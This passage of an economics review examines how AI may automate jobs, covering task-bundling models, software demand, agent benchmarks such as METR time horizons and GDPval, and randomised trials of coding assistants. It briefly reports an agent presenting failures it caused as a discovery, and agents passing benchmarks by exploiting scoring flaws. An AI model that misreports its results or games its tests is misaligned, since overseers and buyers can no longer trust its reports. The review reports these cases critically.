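Weak links also exist within a single job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, where output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

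In a simple example, a worker divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks. Two hours on a task produce quality 1, quality rises in proportion to time, and output is the product of the four qualities, so it starts at 1. If a machine does one task at quality 1, the worker has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33 and output to 2.37. Output would rise even if the machine's quality were only 0.5, because the extra time on the other tasks would more than offset the lower quality. If the machine does three tasks at quality 1, the worker spends the whole day on the fourth and output reaches 4, but if the machine does all four, output falls back to 1.

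So a firm may want to keep the worker long after a machine can do each task as well as the worker used to. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise under partial automation, and that the usual measures of AI exposure, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. The size of the effect depends on assuming that quality rises in proportion to the time spent. A lawyer who spends four times as long on a client's strategy will rarely produce one four times as good. If extra hours soon stop helping, the firm has less reason to keep paying for them.

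In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 percent. Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is more likely if the remaining tasks determine the quality of the service and if better, cheaper service brings in more customers. Otherwise the job may shrink, and fewer people will do it. The effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks are left. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine entries, the remaining work requires more expertise, so wages can rise while employment falls. When it takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify, so wages can fall while employment rises.

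Pay may be a poor guide to how safe a job is from automation. Imas points out that a firm gains more from automating the only human task left in a job than from automating one of twenty, because automating the last one saves the whole salary. A $10 million investment that frees a twentieth of each worker's day may not be worth making, but the same investment could pay for itself if it eliminated the position. Exposure scores therefore understate the risk to jobs built around a single task, such as long-haul driving. A job with many tasks is safer at first, but it becomes more vulnerable as firms automate more of them.

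Two further models suggest that the change could be abrupt. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks therefore adds little output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. The gain comes when machines take over the remaining tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider sequences of steps that AI carries out without a person in between. A human step in the middle requires a handover from AI to the person and another back, so the firm may prefer to let AI do that step too, even if the person has a comparative advantage in it. They also find evidence that AI is more likely to do a step when it already does the neighbouring ones. In software, that would put the review of routine code at greater risk than, for example, a conversation with a customer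 about what to build.

### Deciding and delivering

In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They think AI has already removed most of the human work from the second layer, but that better models alone will not do the same to the other two.

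They argue in part that writing code was never the bottleneck, so making it instant and perfect would change less than people expect. They cite a 2019 paper, based partly on 6,000 developers at Microsoft, whose review of earlier studies found that developers spent 9 to 61 percent of their time coding. They also cite Demirer and colleagues, who found in GitHub records that agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

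Narayanan and Kapoor think deciding is hard to automate because it means weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. AI can take over some of these decisions. But once every company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to decisions that AI cannot yet make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this, because software keeps getting more complex. They draw on Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*, written about 40 years ago, which argued that better tools reduce only the accidental difficulty of programming, such as clumsy languages, and not the essential difficulty of specifying what a program should do.

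They give two arguments for keeping people involved in delivery. The first is that current AI is too unreliable for a team to release critical code that nobody has tested and understood, though better models could defeat this argument. The second is that societies can keep people accountable through law, policy and professional norms even if AI becomes reliable enough. Engineers would then resemble crane operators, who supervise a machine that does the heavy lifting. Narayanan has since gone further. In a slide that Fortune (2026) described in July, the execution layer has shrunk to a sliver and the layers of human work on either side have grown.

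In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Seldo (2026), a software developer who works on evaluating AI, makes the opposite assumption about delivery. Seldo agrees that agents are still mediocre at reviewing, testing, deploying and monitoring code. But nothing in the structure of those jobs seems to prevent agents from learning them, as they learned to write code. Seldo expects agents to take over review and maintenance soon, followed by shipping software and scaling it for more users. People may keep the work of deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making a product pleasant to use, though the last of these is the least secure.

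The two essays therefore agree about deciding but disagree about delivering. Seldo has the better argument on the technical side of delivery. Tests, deployment and monitoring leave records and produce results that a computer can often check, the same features that made code easy to automate. Accountability still requires a person, because a company cannot take an agent to court, but that requirement does not guarantee the person many hours of work. The owner of a building firm answers for every wall without inspecting every brick. If agents became reliable enough, one engineer might answer for work that now occupies fifty, so the law would keep the role but protect few jobs.

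Similarly, there may always be a harder decision for people to make, but a company needs only so many people to make its hardest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if the reviewer's cost *v* stays high in the formula for the cost of an accepted result, (*a* + *v*) / *p*. Whether it does depends on how much checking customers, insurers and courts insist on once agents make fewer mistakes than people.

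### Cheaper software, more software

Total employment can grow even if each program takes less human work, as long as people buy enough extra programs. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

Suppose AI cuts the labour in a program by 75 percent and the price by half. The price falls less than the labour because the developer now pays for compute, or keeps some of the saving as profit. With a constant demand elasticity of 2, halving the price quadruples sales. Four times as many programs at a quarter of the labour each take exactly as many hours as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 41 percent and total hours fall to about 35 percent of their old level. If competition had pushed the price down by the full 75 percent, the results would have been better for workers:

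| Demand elasticity | Total hours if the price falls 50% | Total hours if the price falls 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% of the old level | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 400% |

Employment grows only if sales increase by a larger factor than labour per unit falls. In the example, this requires an elasticity above 2 if the price halves, but only above 1 if the price falls in proportion to labour. Bessen (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, models the second case, assuming competitive markets where labour is the only cost. A seller with market power that doesn't pass the saving on can therefore destroy jobs that competition would have preserved.

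Demand also has to stay elastic. Bessen, an economist, studied American cotton, steel and car manufacturing, and found that employment in each grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, but that employment later fell. During the nineteenth century, the output of an hour's work in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times the labour. When cloth is expensive, a fall in price lets people buy a second set of clothes, and later curtains. Once they have most of the cloth they want, further price cuts bring few new sales. By 2011 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed about 16,000 production workers, down from over 300,000 in 1958, though foreign trade explains some of the loss.

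It is uncertain where software stands on this path. Narayanan and Kapoor place it near the beginning. They contrast it with food, where people can eat only so much, and observe that the world produces a million times as much software as it once did, while the number of American programmers has grown from almost none around 1950 to millions. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Demand has grown enormously, but rising incomes, cheaper computers and the internet all contributed, so this history cannot be used to work out how much of the growth came from lower software prices. Seldo goes further and treats demand as practically infinite over the next ten years, on the grounds that developers would otherwise not earn so much. High pay is evidence that developers are scarce at today's prices, but it is little guide to what would happen if software became ten times cheaper.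 *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that cheaper production may make many new applications worthwhile, but that only data can settle whether total demand grows more than proportionally.

The answer may differ between kinds of software. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that a study of mobile apps found no increase in use after AI made apps easier to build. Consumer apps compete for people's limited waking hours. Businesses, they argue, have room for far more software, because it can take over processes that people still handle by hand. Counting new programs would miss this difference, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) recommends measuring whether people keep using and maintaining them.

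More software also need not mean more work for software companies, because customers might build it themselves. Seldo's dentist, who cannot afford a decent website at current prices, might ask an agent for one instead of hiring anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will become common for serious software. Enthusiasts predicted the same of the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for skilled judgement was the obstacle each time. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because those languages still required the user to write precise instructions, whereas an agent can ask questions and propose the design itself.

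Elastic demand protects wages only when production has a bottleneck that needs workers. If agents can do every step, data centres fill the extra orders and Zhu's ceiling on pay does not change. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on both people wanting much more software and agents remaining poor substitutes for engineers.

### Compute, human time or opportunities

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, combines bottlenecks and demand in one model and asks who gets paid. In the model, workers tackle problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable expert. AI can be either the worker or the expert. Besides people and compute, the model includes a supply of opportunities, meaning problems that somebody will pay to have solved and that are ready to hand to a worker.

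Suppose each solved problem is worth $100 and AI alone solves 80 percent of those it attempts. If there are more problems than compute can handle, the compute for one attempt rents for $80 and the opportunity to work on a problem costs nothing. People keep their jobs because each problem they solve saves expensive compute, and those who know more than the AI earn extra by solving what it cannot. If compute is plentiful and AI can work without a person, compute is free and whoever owns the opportunity, such as a company with many loyal customers, collects the $80. If compute is plentiful but every problem still needs a person, human time is scarce and workers receive everything.

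| Scarce input | Who earns | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Owners of compute, and workers who save it | All have jobs; those who know more than the AI handle harder problems |
| Opportunities, with AI that can work alone | Owners of opportunities | Those who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| Human time, because AI cannot work alone | Workers | All have jobs, but pay differs less between them |

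Cheap compute can therefore leave workers with nearly all the income or drive many of them out of work. The outcome depends on whether the AI is autonomous, which can't be determined from its test scores alone. Garicano gives the example of radiology. AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but their pay later reached record levels because hospitals still need a person to handle unusual cases and take responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect predict that software will stay in the table's last row. Even there, the best engineers would lose part of their premium, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a capable AI.

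Entrepreneurs can create new opportunities for AI by turning vague needs into problems it can work on. This means specifying the need, finding the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. Say this preparation costs $30 per opportunity and AI is expected to produce $80 of value. Entrepreneurs then keep creating opportunities until compute is scarce again and the amount each one uses rents for $50, so people can once more earn something by saving compute. If the preparation costs $90, entrepreneurs create no new opportunities, and AI fills only those that already exist. In Garicano's model, mass redundancy requires all three of autonomous AI, more compute than opportunities, and a high cost of creating new opportunities.

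This complicates the dispute over delivery. Agents that can test and review their own work hurt workers by reducing the need for people, but they also make it cheaper to turn needs into paid jobs, which helps workers as long as compute is scarce. The model does not specify how long compute would stay scarce. Garicano also assumes that each new opportunity costs the same, whereas in practice entrepreneurs would presumably take up the easiest needs first.

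### Work that people want a person to do

Some human work might keep its price even if all these arguments fail and machines can do every step alone. A concert by a robot is a different product from a concert by a person, even if the sound is identical, so the suppliers are not interchangeable as they would be for a commodity.

Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer buys. This sector includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and the arts. The historical parallel is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites research by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three quarters of such shifts between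 sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Imas also has experimental evidence that people value things more when others cannot have them. With Kristof Madarasz, he found that participants would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not get it. In a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent but that of AI-generated prints by only 21 percent, apparently because people assumed that AI could always make more.

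The experiments show a real preference for human work, though on purchases far smaller than a career's wages. The spending data are harder to interpret. Rich families pay for good schools and attentive doctors partly because they value human contact and partly because no machine yet does the work as well, and AI would remove only the second reason. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in relational work, but that count doesn't separate the two reasons either. The argument hardly applies to programmers, since few customers care whether a person wrote their payroll software.

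The economist Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how even a mild preference for human work could in principle dominate the economy. Suppose people get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, however many they have, and at most 1 from human work. In Trammell's formula, satisfaction is

10 × (1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human work. Prices follow the value of one more unit. With one unit of each per person, labour gets about 9 percent of spending. With five units of machine-made goods it gets 52 percent, and with ten units 99 percent. People have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing, while human work remains as scarce as before.

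Trammell nevertheless thinks human-made goods will probably not keep the labour share high in the long run. Other things stay scarce too, such as minerals, unspoilt beaches and patented products. Contests such as wars and lawsuits could also keep absorbing machine work, however much each side already has. Human services also take up the customer's time, and an evening at a human concert might one day mean giving up something far more enjoyable. Trammell compares this with horses, which most people would not go back to riding even for free, now that cars are better.

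The largest problem for the argument is that its formula fixes the list of goods, while AI would add to it. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. After a thousand years of growth, the share of income that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people invented other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Being the only genuine version of something also does not stop customers from finding other things they like. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although nobody else can sell it.

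In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell applies this to the spending of the rich. Billionaires' purchases show how people with more money choose among today's goods, but they are weak evidence of how those people would choose among goods that AI has yet to invent. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy in rich countries as AI makes other things cheap. Both could be right for different periods, because new goods take time to develop. A preference for human teachers or nurses could support many jobs for decades before people switched to better alternatives.

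As in Restrepo's model, a falling labour share need not mean lower pay, and Trammell takes no position on whether wages will rise. It also matters how widely the income from human-made goods would spread. A few famous performers can serve an audience of millions through recordings, so the labour share might not fall even if most people earned little of it. Care and teaching would spread the income more widely, since a nurse can look after only a limited number of patients. But displaced office workers could train for those jobs, and their competition would hold pay down even if patients refused to be treated by a machine.

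## Tests of AI agents doing whole jobs alone

Whether human work keeps its price depends largely on which steps still need a person. Researchers test this by giving an agent a whole job, leaving it to work alone and judging the result. The best-known tests give very different impressions. In November 2026, the leading public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In the same month, no model completed any task to the standard that one small research group sets for its own staff.

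### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. "Long" refers to the time a skilled person needs, since agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires contractors with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow contractor distorts less than an ordinary average. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

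*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase in a year instead of a little over threefold. It also added much longer tasks, because METR's previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from these new tasks, all of which have answers that METR can check.

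A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for most employers. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a slope (*β*) of 1. If the same slope held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, 90 percent of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 99 percent figure is the least certain, because the curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30.

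A buyer also can't always fix a failure by trying again. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always completed about a third of these tasks, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50 percent on a first attempt and only 67 percent with unlimited attempts.

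The level of the horizon is uncertain too. In a January note, METR (2026) put the error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. Much of the uncertainty is about how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in these human times could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the true figure might be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the other direction. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look easier than they are, and including those attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this analysis, so the pace of improvement is much better established than the level. However, Faisal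 (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times for the newest tasks are estimates.

METR rejects the idea that its graph is a sign AI may soon replace a large part of the office workforce, though people often share it as one, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an eight-hour task may take much less time for someone who already knows the project. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and results that a computer can score, and agents did worse on the messier ones.

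The November update also included some untidy work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this task, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

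### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients paid for, drawn from 23 fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to return finished work. Evaluators compare it with the freelancer's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass.

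In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the jobs. Nearly half of the failures were poor work, and more than a third were incomplete, such as a video that stopped after a few seconds. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but that this gain alone shows it can do work that AI could not do before.

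Of the four tests, this one comes closest to a market for commoditised labour, because evaluators judge, much as a customer would, whether the AI's work is an acceptable substitute for the freelancer's. At 41 percent, a client with five such projects could expect about two acceptable results, without knowing in advance which two. The evaluators' main aid was a finished human version, which the client wouldn't have unless somebody had already paid a freelancer to make it. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require talking to the client, though many freelancers learn what the client wants that way.

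### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* covers more ordinary office work. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. They turned pieces of their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Another professional from the same occupation compares the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

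When OpenAI published the test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48 percent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half of their comparisons, so a score a little above 50 percent is roughly parity. A score of 83 percent means that the professionals who graded the work usually liked the model's version of a well-described assignment at least as much as a colleague's, not that the model can do 83 percent of the work in those occupations. Two graders agreed with each other only about 71 percent of the time.

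The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a newer version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge replaces the professionals and ranks the models' work. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on it, although Fable 5.2 passes about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. Such a ranking can identify the better model, but it doesn't estimate how often either model's work would satisfy a professional.

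Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They argue that many everyday tasks already don't justify the price of the strongest models, so they built a rival test around demanding fields such as chip design and biology. That is a sensible way to track the most capable AI. But GDPval, which includes estate agents and civil servants, is more useful for claims about office work in general, and everyday tasks are the most likely to become commodities first.

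### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to AI only if it met all of them. Every one of these results would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

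In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but average grades were about 82 percent for Fable 5.2 and 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. High grades are compatible with no passes because, as in the O-ring model, one failure can spoil the whole task. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 82 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14 percent of the time. At 97 percent per requirement, it would meet all ten 74 percent of the time. A model could therefore improve for a long time without passing any tasks and then suddenly pass many.

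Hong found that in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where assignments are clearer.

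AI can do more of Epoch's work than "No model met the standard on any task" suggests, because the researchers had already removed a task that AI does well. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the researchers dropped chart-making from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. Two Claude models also matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analysing a data centre. Epoch is a single research organisation, and its work probably involves more open-ended judgement than the average office job.

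### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how fully each test describes the task to the agent. METR writes its instructions so that a stranger could follow them. GDPval tasks come with a detailed request and the necessary files. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened those requests so that it had to work out more for itself. The models Epoch tested had to gather context and infer unwritten standards from examples, as a new employee would.

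METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Code can pass its tests and still need hours of tidying before a team would accept it. Some agents also pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR's staff look for these cases and correct the scores. A buyer who relied on automatic tests alone would pay for work that passed this way.

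| Test | What the agent is given | Who judges the result | Condition of a commodity it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Complete instructions and clear criteria for success | Mostly a computer | Interchangeable suppliers, for work that already meets the conditions on specifying and checking |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files, with no chance to ask questions | Evaluators who also see the freelancer's version | Interchangeable suppliers |
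| GDPval | A professional's detailed request and reference files | A professional who does not know which version is human | Interchangeable suppliers |
| Epoch AI's own work | An assignment, with context to find and examples to learn from | Epoch's staff, against a full list of requirements | Whether an employer can specify the work, and whether AI can replace its staff |

Agents' performance also depends on the kind of task. When METR applied its method to tasks that require viewing a screen and using a mouse, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models processed images poorly. Many freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index end in a video or a building design, which may help explain why agents did so badly there in 2025 while they were near parity on GDPval's documents. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming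 and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. METR's main tasks also come from these favourable fields.

Companies that build AI have begun to measure their agents on everyday work, where the agents do much worse than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's agents perform on research tasks from its own staff. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The 46 percent success rate implies a 50 percent horizon of perhaps a few hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks.

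Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success. OpenAI internally recorded horizons of about 16 minutes, and Google about 9 minutes. Naam estimates that the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on other tests, and the companies may define a task's length differently. Staff may also save their hardest problems for the agents. Even if the ratios were three times too high, the METR horizons would still be more than ten times as long as the companies' own.

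So a model's score on well-defined tasks is a poor guide to how much of a real job it can do, though it may reliably indicate which parts an employer could separate out and give to the model. A firm that wants cheap machine labour can also make the work easier for agents by writing fuller instructions and better automatic tests. Someone has to do that extra work, and in Garicano's model its cost helps determine whether people stay employed.

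### Benchmarks as economic evidence

None of the scores measure the fourth condition of a commodity, supply at near-constant cost. An agent gets the same score whether it spends 50 cents or $500 on computing, so a model could match every freelancer in the Remote Labor Index and still lose the work because it costs more. Researchers also normally run a few hundred tasks, not the millions that would strain the supply of chips.

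The cost of supervision is also missing, because the researchers pay it. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders took more than an hour on average to choose between two finished versions, and they didn't have to repair a faulty one. If AI could do this checking, the reviewer's time *v* would shrink and the cost of an accepted result would fall too. The evidence so far is discouraging for routine use on open-ended work. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and if an agent can't tell its good work from its bad, its employer has to do all the checking.

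Test scores are also weak evidence about adoption. Epoch began using AI for basic charts once the results were usually acceptable, which suggests that adoption can follow quickly when an organisation has tested a tool on its own work. Most firms have not done this. They may also have confidential files they will not share with an AI company, or a contract that names a responsible person. But a firm may still adopt an agent that fails every whole task, because a draft that meets 82 percent of the requirements can save an employee time.

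Predicting wages from these scores is harder still. If agents passed every project in the Remote Labor Index next year, freelance animators' pay might collapse, or clients might order so many more animations that animators who directed the agents earned more than before. The outcome would depend on how much demand grew as prices fell and on whether directing agents remained a human task. The index measures neither. It also doesn't measure what people achieve when they work with agents, which is how most programmers use AI. To measure that, researchers have to time people working with and without the tools, as METR has done in separate trials with developers.

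## Randomised experiments with programmers

Programmers who choose to use AI may be more skilled than those who don't, or may save it for the jobs it does well, so comparing work done with and without it is a poor test of the tool. If a coin toss decides who gets AI, or which tasks people may use it on, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the tool.

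### Trials of autocomplete

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 95 hired freelance programmers, 45 of whom were randomly given GitHub Copilot. It ran in May and June 2022, shortly before Copilot's general release. Everyone wrote the same JavaScript program, a simple web server. They were timed until their code passed twelve automatic tests, and faster work earned more pay. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) ran from 21 to 89 percent.

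According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, this became the most repeated productivity figure in the work it surveyed, although it came from GitHub's own researchers and a single short exercise. The exercise also suited the tool unusually well, because somebody had already specified the job completely and written the tests, which ordinarily takes up much of a programmer's time.

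Three companies then tried Copilot on their own staff: Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines the results for 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26.08 percent more tasks a week, measured in pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is about 6 to 46 percent. If they worked the same hours, they spent about 21 percent less time on each task.

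The interval is wide partly because Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in 63 percent of weeks, and partly because few people took up the offer of Copilot. Only 8.5 percent of the Microsoft staff offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5 percent only after reminders five months later. Cui and colleagues therefore had to scale up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on users. For example, if offering a tool raises a group's output by 10 percent and only 40 percent of the group use it, the effect on each user is 25 percent. Soon after the reminders, the control group began asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial in May 2023.

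At Microsoft, the only company that supplied data on seniority, recent hires and junior staff completed significantly more tasks with Copilot, while longer-serving and senior staff did not. A tool that mostly helps beginners narrows the differences in what programmers can produce, which is a small step towards making them interchangeable. But these trials ended before agents existed, and programmers using autocomplete still had to decide what to build and whether each suggestion was right.

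### METR's trial of early 2025

By 2025, code editors had begun to include agents. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested these tools on real work for METR. They argued that exercises used in earlier trials, such as the JavaScript server, resemble code that the models saw in training, and that counts of pull requests can rise simply because people split their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues counter that company habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Becker and colleagues avoided the pull request problem by defining each task before deciding whether AI was allowed.

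METR recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed jobs they already needed to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on each job. Of the 246 jobs, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not, and they took about two hours on average. Developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes requested in code review, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

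Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates, and the 19 percent figure corrects for this.

The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. Someone who cared only about speed, and always knew when AI would help, could not have been slowed down by having the option. So the developers either misjudged when to use it, accepted slower work because it was less tiring, or used it more than usual because they were in a study. Some reported that the study made them use it more, but they slowed down about as much as the rest.

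Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

| Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too much confidence in AI | Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent |
| Deep knowledge of the project | The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew more about |
| Large, complicated code | Projects averaged over 1.1 million lines, and developers said AI did worse on code of this size |
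| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code |
| Unwritten rules | Developers said AI missed things that regular contributors know but nobody has written down |

The trial was too small to show how much each cause contributed, but together they fit the formula for the cost of an accepted result, (*a* + *v*) / *p*. Computing cost the developers nothing, so *a* was zero, but they accepted only 44 percent of suggestions and so had to look at about 2.3 for each one they kept. Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output or doing nothing visible.

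Inexperience with Cursor is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown than it seems. Only 44 percent of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. The models were also current at the time.

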